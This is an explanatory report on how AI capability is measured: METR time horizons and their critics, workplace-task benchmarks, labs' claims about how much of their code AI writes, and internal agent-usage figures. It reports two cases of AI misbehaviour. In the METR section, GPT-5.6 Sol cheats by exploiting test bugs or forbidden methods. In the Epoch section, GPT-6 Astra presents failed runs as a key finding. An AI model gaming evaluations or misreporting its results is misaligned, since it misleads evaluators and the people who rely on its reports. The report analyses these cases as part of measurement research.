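METR starts with more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, including those in RE-Bench. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR researcher David Rein gives examples in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, and one of them is to fix the control software of a four-wheeled robot that slips as it follows a curve.

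When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one slow person from dominating the result. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long, rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

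An agent then attempts each task six times. It does well on short tasks and worse on long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon and *b* equal to 1 would succeed on 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

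A four-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but nobody can convert the horizon into a task speed-up. An agent with a four-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every four-hour task. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

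### Too few long tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Recent growth has been faster. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

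In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. It then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from these figures alone which model is better. The upper end of the Mythos Preview interval is 6.5 times the lower end, a gap of 2.7 doublings, or eight months of progress even at the faster rate.

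The intervals are so wide because METR has few tasks of this length. Locating the point where an agent succeeds half the time requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that point. Suppose the invented agent improves until it solves five out of ten tasks that take people 20 hours. With *b* still equal to 1, and considering only those tasks, its horizon is 20 hours. If it solves one more, the estimate rises to 30 hours. If it had solved 50 out of 100 such tasks, one more success would raise the estimate to only 20.8 hours. If the agent solves all ten, the results set no upper limit on its horizon.

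METR's real estimates use the whole set of tasks, but they have the same weakness. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the result for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. Rein also called the measurement "extremely noisy." The human times are less certain for long tasks, too. Another METR researcher, Cotra (2026), notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that they are more often guesses than measurements.

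METR could add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month off work to try it.

### Counting attempts that break the rules

A different problem arose in June 2026, when METR (2026) detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. Software flags suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

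METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. For Sol, it also calculated results with these attempts counted as successes and with them left out.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. This difference comes entirely from a scoring rule, and it equals more than a year of progress at a doubling every 89 days. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

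Each way of scoring attempts in which the agent cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the agent's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for something it never demonstrated. Excluding them loses data, and in Sol's case it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The remaining tasks did little to limit the upper end of METR's estimate, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

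The usual method makes the most sense for measuring how much an agent helps with research, since a faked result has no value and takes time to detect. Someone assessing danger has more reason to worry about the higher figures, because a developer might later train the cheating away and leave the ability. In either case, the estimate depends on how many cheating attempts reviewers catch, because those they miss count as successes. It may also depend on the harness. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different horizons for the same model even if they would score each run the same way.

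METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other models in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI R&D. But it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on its own measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

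### Critics of the human times

Even with many long tasks and no cheating, a time horizon would be unreliable if the human times used to calculate it were unreliable. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these times are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. Most of the tasks in the original study came from a collection called HCAST. METR had 286 successful human attempts at 97 of the HCAST tasks, or about three per task. It recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which could reward slow work, although it also paid bonuses for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

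METR agrees that its human times are probably too long, because the participants lacked the background knowledge of people who do such work every day. It therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Its main defense is that overestimating every time by the same factor wouldn't change how fast the horizons grow. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and agents would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than the graph implies, a delay of about ten months at the recent pace or two years at the older one.

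Witkin replies that the errors may differ from task to task. A specialist might finish a "ten-hour" task in two hours but save little time on a five-minute one. True task lengths would then span a narrower range than METR's estimates, and horizons would be growing more slowly than they appear to.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to test part of this dispute. METR's original analysis treats each human time as exactly known. The reanalysis added the uncertainty from having few attempts, from people who failed, and from tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. An error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%,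 so some flaws in the human times make agents look worse than they are. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would require more data. If METR did, long tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, the opposite of the error that Witkin suspects.

Even if time horizons double at a steady rate, each doubling may not be an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 is within this range, so that part of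 the graph probably exaggerates the progress. Outside the range, the relationship was close to a straight line, and the more recent gains do not have this problem.

Memorization could also distort the trend. Witkin reports that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which may have been in models' training data. Memorization would raise scores on some tasks and not others, and better human timings wouldn't correct for it.

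Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. They are scored automatically, seldom penalize a single mistake, involve no other people or agents, and take place in settings that don't change while the agent works. Kwa and colleagues had rated how "messy" their tasks were, meaning how much they resembled real work in such ways, and no model in their study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. However, it came from models released by early 2025, so it is a poor guide to present success rates. Performance across those models had also been improving at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks.

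METR accepts that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in several kinds of software and reasoning tests, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Self-driving improved more slowly, with about 0.6 doublings a year. These results counter the criticism that exponential growth is peculiar to METR's own tasks, but they also mean that the horizon for one kind of work is a bad guide to the horizon for another.

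### Longer and more open-ended tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that addresses both the shortage of long tasks and the lack of realism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI R&D. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added one group of tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, and another group of open-ended tasks that require judgment.

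Some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse on tasks where METR's staff had to judge the result. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. This is real research work, and it resembles the part of the shadow evaluations where agents did badly, because designing a good evaluation depends on deciding what evidence would answer a question. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did not match human performance.

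The evaluation-design result can be read in different ways. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps the best designs came close to a standard METR's staff would accept but were not good enough to use. Either way, the ratings suggest real improvement in a year, though two verbal grades cannot show how fast models are improving or when they will be clearly good enough. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

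Long tasks also have a drawback. METR can't afford to time many people on work that lasts for weeks, so the scale has to rely more on estimates of human time, and any error in those estimates directly affects the horizon. The results come with robustness checks and diagnostics. A month earlier, Fithian had recommended that evaluators publish diagnostic plots with time horizons, especially as they extend their tests to longer tasks. These plots can show, for instance, whether tasks estimated to take people longer are also harder for AI.

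Part of the disagreement is about whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Labs can train models much more easily on checkable tasks than on tasks such as choosing a research direction. In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the gap. It compares 80% horizons on the companies' internal work with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks using the ECI, an index that combines many test results. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares the internal figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available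 on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is fairer because the ratio of 133 compares one company's model with a stronger model from elsewhere.

A gap of this kind at 80% is hard to interpret. One objection Naam addresses is that some internal tasks may have been impossible. The invented agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, because of missing files or contradictory instructions, for example, its 80% horizon falls from an hour to 15 minutes even though its ability has not changed. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon at all. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon less, so comparing 50% horizons would better show how much of the gap reflects weaker performance. But unclear assignments are common in a workplace, and a good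 employee would notice the problem and ask, so it would be wrong to dismiss every such failure as a fault in the data.

### Work that someone would accept

An automatic test usually checks whether a program produces the right outputs. The maintainer of a codebase also has to consider whether other people will understand the code, whether it fits with the rest of the system and whether it solves the actual problem. In a follow-up to its original study, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. An engineer who gets code that passes the tests but fails this wider judgment still has work to do, and the time horizon does not include that work.

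Paid freelance projects provide a stricter test. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the index launched, the best agent scored 2.5%. Stronger harnesses account for some of the rise. Many of the projects are in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design, so the low scores are weak evidence about research engineering. But the sixfold increase is consistent with METR's finding that AI performance can differ greatly between kinds of work while improving similarly fast.

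Epoch AI has tested AI agents on tasks closer to research, drawn from its own employees' work. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch wrote a rubric for each task with the same requirements it would apply to an employee. Agents had to gather context and use tools, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent.

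The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The average also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the tasks, because the agents may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

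One failure resembled those in the shadow evaluations. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Agents generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

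Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. The index can therefore rank models correctly without showing whether the best one is good enough for a particular job.

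The trial is limited evidence about frontier labs. It uses a few tasks from one organization, whose work is largely writing and presentation rather than training models. Its all-or-nothing standard can also hide how much an imperfect draft helps an employee. Epoch drops tasks that AI has learned to do, which keeps the average low even as agents take on more of the work. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

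## Claims about the share of code written by AI

Frontier labs publish figures on their own daily work, and their executives most often quote the share of code that AI writes. Google's reported share rose from a quarter to three-quarters in eighteen months, and Anthropic's from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen. But the companies count different things, and a lab can reach a very high share without working much faster.

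### The claims in order

| Date | Speaker | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google | "more than a quarter of all new code" | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "90 percent of the code" | A forecast for three to six months later; whose code is unclear |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic" | Anthropic's code, with no definition |
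| October 2025 | Amodei | "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | The 90% forecast, applied to Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "almost all new code" | Code by staff who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, Anthropic | "100% for two+ months now" | One engineer's own code |
| April 2026 | Pichai | 75% of new code | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
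| Spring 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | "80% of your code" | Code that agents write, for an unspecified "you" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | "more than 80% of the code we merge" | Merged lines that the company can trace to Claude |

Google has the longest series of figures. Its chief executive, Pichai, gave the first on an earnings call on October 29, 2024 (McKenna, 2024, in Fortune). Futurism quotes the full sentence, in which Pichai added that engineers review and accept the code. The share had reached 50% by the fall of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Early in 2026, Anat Ashkenazi, an executive at Google's parent company, also put it at about 50%, but Computer Weekly quotes Ashkenazi as crediting "coding agents". The phrase "generated by AI" could also include autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines as someone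 types. If Ashkenazi meant agents alone, AI's total share, including autocomplete, was already above half.

Pichai said on April 22, 2026 that AI generated 75% of new code at Google. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, stresses that engineers increasingly act as reviewers. Six months later, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still used the April figure.

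OpenAI's claims are vaguer. At a company event in October 2025, Altman credited almost all new code to "Codex users", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman* (2025). An engineer who asks Codex for help once a week and writes everything else by hand is also a Codex user, so the statement reflects how widely engineers had adopted Codex and doesn't give the share of code it wrote.

At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that agents had gone from writing 20% of "your code" to 80% within December 2025, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80% Of Code*. That sounds like a remark about programmers in general, but the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) applies the figure to OpenAI. In an earlier interview, Brockman had used the same two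 numbers for the share of typical engineering tasks that models could do. A model that can do 80% of tasks could still write much less than 80% of the code, or much more if the tasks it handles are the long ones. OpenAI has published a precise figure for a different measure, that Codex produces 99.8% of the tokens (word pieces) that AI tools generate inside the company each week, but that count includes the legal and finance departments.

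The claims of 100% came from individuals. Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, posted in January 2026 that Claude had written all of Cherny's code for more than two months, without even small edits by hand. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon made a similar claim. Cherny also put the share across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", but a company spokesperson told Fortune the same month that it was between 70% and 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

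### Checking the 90% forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, carefully checked Amodei's forecast. In October 2025 Amodei had told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei limited the claim to many teams, "not uniformly", but several news articles reported the stronger version.

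Greenblatt concluded in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the forecast had been wrong. AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but the average across Anthropic was "more like 50%". If the count included all code that was at all useful, even scripts run only once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check the 50% figure. Greenblatt's account does explain how an employee could sincerely report 90% at a conference that fall while the company average was far lower.

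At the time, Greenblatt expected the 90% mark to arrive 9 to 15 months after Amodei's forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's later figures fit this fairly well. Fourteen months after the forecast, Claude's share of merged code was over 80%, by a count the company considers conservative. Amodei was therefore right about the direction but too early by at least several months.

This judgment reads Amodei's forecast generously, as applying only to Anthropic. Shares elsewhere were much lower. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* that Nolan cites found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions US programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated an average of 42% for 2025, but that figure includes code that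 AI only "significantly assisted".

Greenblatt also urged Anthropic to publish an official number and explain how it had measured it. Anthropic did so in June 2026, saying it could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into production. It added that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code, which is much the same explanation for the gap as Greenblatt's.

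### How one codebase gives 50% and 90%

Suppose a small company merged 10,000 lines of code into its shared codebase in a month, and AI wrote 5,000 of them. The lines came in 100 pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a programmer or an agent submits for review before merging. Ninety of the pull requests contained some AI-written code. The company's tools team, which uses agents for nearly everything, merged 2,500 of the lines, and AI wrote 2,250 of those. Staff also had AI write 40,000 lines of scripts for checking data and plotting results, then threw them away.

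| What the company counts | Total | From AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, whole company | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines, tools team only | 2,500 | 2,250 | 90% |
| Pull requests with any AI-written code | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| All lines, including throwaway scripts | 50,000 | 45,000 | 90% |

All four percentages are correct, so an executive who wants to impress investors can cite any of the last three, and a skeptic can cite 50%. The last row is the least stable, because nobody keeps good records of throwaway code and agents can produce any amount of it. A lab could push the share close to 100% by counting the programs that models write during training. Greenblatt excluded those programs and counted only the kinds of work that human employees sometimes do.

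Throwaway code matters more at a lab than at most software companies. A researcher may write a script to compare two training runs and never use it again, yet that script can be more valuable than a merged change to an internal website. Merged lines are easier to count, and someone decided they were worth keeping, but the count leaves out a lot of research work.

"New code" and "the company's code" are also different. If engineers add a million lines to a codebase of 10 million human-written lines, and AI writes 75% of the new lines, AI has written about 7% of the resulting codebase. Pichai's figures are for new code. The Next Web's headline about OpenAI could mean either.

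### Who counts as the author

Most code at these companies now passes through both an AI system and a person, so measuring AI's share requires a rule for assigning credit. Suppose an agent drafts a function of 100 lines. An engineer deletes 30 of them, adds 20 and submits the change, leaving 90 lines, 70 of which came from the agent. Counting line by line puts AI's share at 78%. Crediting the whole change to whoever produced the first draft makes it 100%, and crediting whoever submitted the change makes it 0%.

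Engineers at Google review and approve the generated code, but Pichai's statements don't explain how code is counted when engineers rewrite part of it before approving it. According to The Next Web, Brockman's 80% could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines or that it plays some part in 80% of the coding. The outlet considers the second closer to what he meant, since he also said it was hard to know what percentage AI did not write.

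Ordinary software automatically generates many files, such as lists of the exact versions of other programs that a project needs. Anthropic includes these lines in its total but doesn't credit them to Claude. If 100 merged lines included 80 from Claude, 10 from an engineer and 10 from an automatic generator, Claude's share would be 80% of the total but 89% of the lines written by Claude or the engineer. Anthropic's tracking system also misses some of what Claude writes. For both reasons, the published figure understates Claude's share of the code that Claude and people write.

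Even a perfect count of lines wouldn't show who made the decisions. Amodei qualified his 90% forecast by saying that programmers would still have to specify the overall design and what the program was supposed to do. Cherny no longer edits code by hand but still chooses what to build. The share of code written by AI mostly concerns Build on Epoch AI's task list and has little to do with Decide or Design.

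### What a share implies about output

The share alone can't show how much more a company produces, because that also depends on how much code people still write. If AI writes a share *s* of the code, then

total output compared with before = (human-written code compared with before) / (1 − *s*)

Pichai's figure of 75% AI-written code at Google could mean that engineers type as much as they did before AI and total output has quadrupled, or that total output is unchanged and they type a quarter as much. Google has not said how much its total output has changed.

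A large rise in output may have only a small effect on productivity. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make its engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. Staff may also use AI more than is efficient, either to learn how to use it or to try out their own company's product. A commenter on the post found Greenblatt's guess surprising and expected at least a fourfold gain, reasoning that engineers at a good company are responsible for what they submit, so if AI-written code added little, the quality of merged code must have dropped sharply.

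That objection is reasonable if "low-value" means badly written, but code can also work perfectly and still not matter much, like the extra tools people build only because AI makes it easy. The number of merged lines therefore depends on what people choose to build as well as how fast they build it.

### Eight times as much code per engineer

Unlike the other labs, Anthropic has also published a figure for output. Its engineers merged about the same number of lines of code per day from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it. It was about 2.5 times the 2024 level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic attributes the steeper rise in 2026 to models that work for longer on their own.

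Output grew 2.3-fold in one quarter and 1.4-fold in the next. Two quarters are too few to show that growth is slowing, and growth will be unusually high in a quarter when staff gain access to a much better model.

Anthropic compares current output with 2021–2025 in its introduction but with 2024 in the main text. Output was flat until the end of 2024, so any baseline period before 2025 gives the same multiple. Including 2025 would raise the baseline somewhat and reduce the multiple, so Anthropic probably used 2024 for its calculation.

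The denominator is less clear. Anthropic refers to engineers in the text and people in its chart, and it describes the result both as an average and as the output of a typical engineer. The two can differ widely. If one person in a team of ten merges 50 times as much code as before and the other nine merge 3.3 times as much, the average is about 8 times, but the typical engineer merges 3.3 times as much. Someone like Cherny, who reported 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, could raise an average considerably. The figure could also rise if researchers or designers who rarely merged code before now do so with Claude's help, depending on whether Anthropic counts them as engineers.

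According to the two published figures, an engineer's output is 8 times its 2024 level and Claude wrote 80% of it. The remaining 20% would then be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, when Claude's share was tiny. It seems unlikely that engineers now write 60% more code by hand, especially since some have stopped writing code altogether. More likely, as Anthropic suggests, much of the remainder is automatically generated code or Claude's work that the tracking system missed, in which case Claude's true share is probably well above 80%.

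Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality. It says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the count. But the count can still be inflated unintentionally. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Nolan cites, has observed that models tend to overcomplicate code and leave behind dead code, which no longer does anything.

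Some of the increase comes from work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably not have assigned someone to them for that long. For the same reason, when Epoch AI analyzed the public code for Codex, it treated the time engineers would have needed to write the code by hand as an upper limit on the time they saved.

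Modest allowances for both effects reduce the eightfold increase a lot. To use invented numbers, if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and a third of the merged work is work nobody would have done before, the increase falls to 8 / 1.5 × 2/3, or about 3.6. The true figure under these assumptions would be somewhat higher, because the extra work has some value. It would still describe only coding, and the effect on research would be smaller still.

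Code quality could raise or lower the estimate. According to Anthropic, many of its staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not everyone there agrees. If they are right, some of the growth up to early 2026 came from code that was somewhat harder to maintain, and this is less true of the later growth. Staff opinion is weak evidence here because problems with a codebase can take years to appear.

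Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the figures, which it published on June 4, 2026, about a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). This is a good reason for outside checks, but the warning about lines of code and the footnotes on attribution make the figures more credible than executives' remarks on stage.

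### Whether more code means more finished software

GitHub recorded roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, it was recording 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Few people would claim that the amount of useful software has also grown fourteenfold, so writing more code does not seem to produce proportionally more useful software.

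Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured part of that gap in a 2026 study, which MIT Sloan summarized in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release.

The simplest explanation is that much of the added coding activity was either worth little or had not yet reached users. Each release might also contain more improvements than before, and downloads depend on how many people want a program, which faster coding does little to change. But if the extra code had made the programs much better, more people would probably have wanted them.

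*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports more favorable results from a single company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Among the 802 developers studied, pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that AI fills a codebase with broken code that someone soon has to remove.

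The doubling is harder to interpret because developers were ordered to submit twice as many pull requests. They can split one change into two, which produces the same numbers as doing twice the work. A stable revert rate doesn't rule out code that nobody needed, or faults that engineers repaired with a further change, which is often easier than undoing the original.

Code review is one reason that gains in coding productivity do not lead to equal gains in software output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million records from 718 companies, including code changes, task lists and calendars. Because the companies adopted AI tools at different times, the study could compare changes in work at companies that had just adopted them with changes at companies that had not yet done so. This comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have developed in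 similar ways. Coding productivity rose with both assistants and agents, but software output did not rise as much. With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

This helps reconcile the other two results. The firm that He and colleagues studied could merge twice as many changes without reverting more of them if its reviewers caught the additional faults beforehand, but the reviewers' time should then be counted against the gain. The amount of merged code per developer reflects that time only if reviewing leaves people with less time to write their own code.

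None of these studies covered a frontier lab, and it isn't obvious how the results would differ at one. Labs have stronger models and staff who know how to use them, and much of their code runs experiments and is never used by customers. A script that two researchers will use for a week needs less review than a payment system. But a bug in training code can waste a great deal of computing power, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there too. It now has Claude check every proposed change before merging. When Anthropic ran the same check on old changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Automated review can therefore relieve only some of the pressure on human reviewers.

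The labs also give a few examples of finished work. Cherny's team at Anthropic built Cowork, an agent for managing files, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Google completed a complex migration of existing software to a new system six times faster than it could have a year earlier. The time taken to finish a project is a more relevant measure than the number of lines AI wrote. But each company picked its own example, and Google's comparison is with engineers who already had the AI tools of 2025, so neither example shows how long the work would have taken without AI.

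## Company records of agent use and experiments

Besides code, a lab's systems record how long agents run, what staff ask them to do and how many experiments people start. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published such figures for its own research staff in *Research acceleration*. It also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures might suggest.

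### Agent-workdays

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, added up across all agents, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the count includes subagents, which other agents start to handle part of a job. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

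*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex, counts gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as running time. It excludes longer gaps, during which the agent is often waiting for its user. If the September figure follows the same rule, an agent that writes a script for 5 minutes, waits 25 minutes for a test and reads the results for 3 minutes has run for 33 minutes. If the test takes 40 minutes, the agent has run for only 8 minutes.

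The 3.1 figure is based on running time, so it could overstate or understate how much human work the agents did. An agent can spend all night on a bad idea, or three agents can attempt the same problem so that a researcher can keep the best answer. But an hour of agent time can also replace much more than an hour of human work. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude took about two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken two to three days.

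Use also varies widely between people. Across all departments, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on June 11. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which requires running several agents at once. OpenAI's September report uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organization, including some who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide other support. It would therefore count an engineer whose agents maintain test machines the same way as a scientist whose agents try out a new training method.

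### Spending and tokens

By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures use the prices outside customers pay, not OpenAI's own costs. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its staff use and that extra use costs them little. Staff therefore have less reason than a paying customer to ask whether a task is worth the money.

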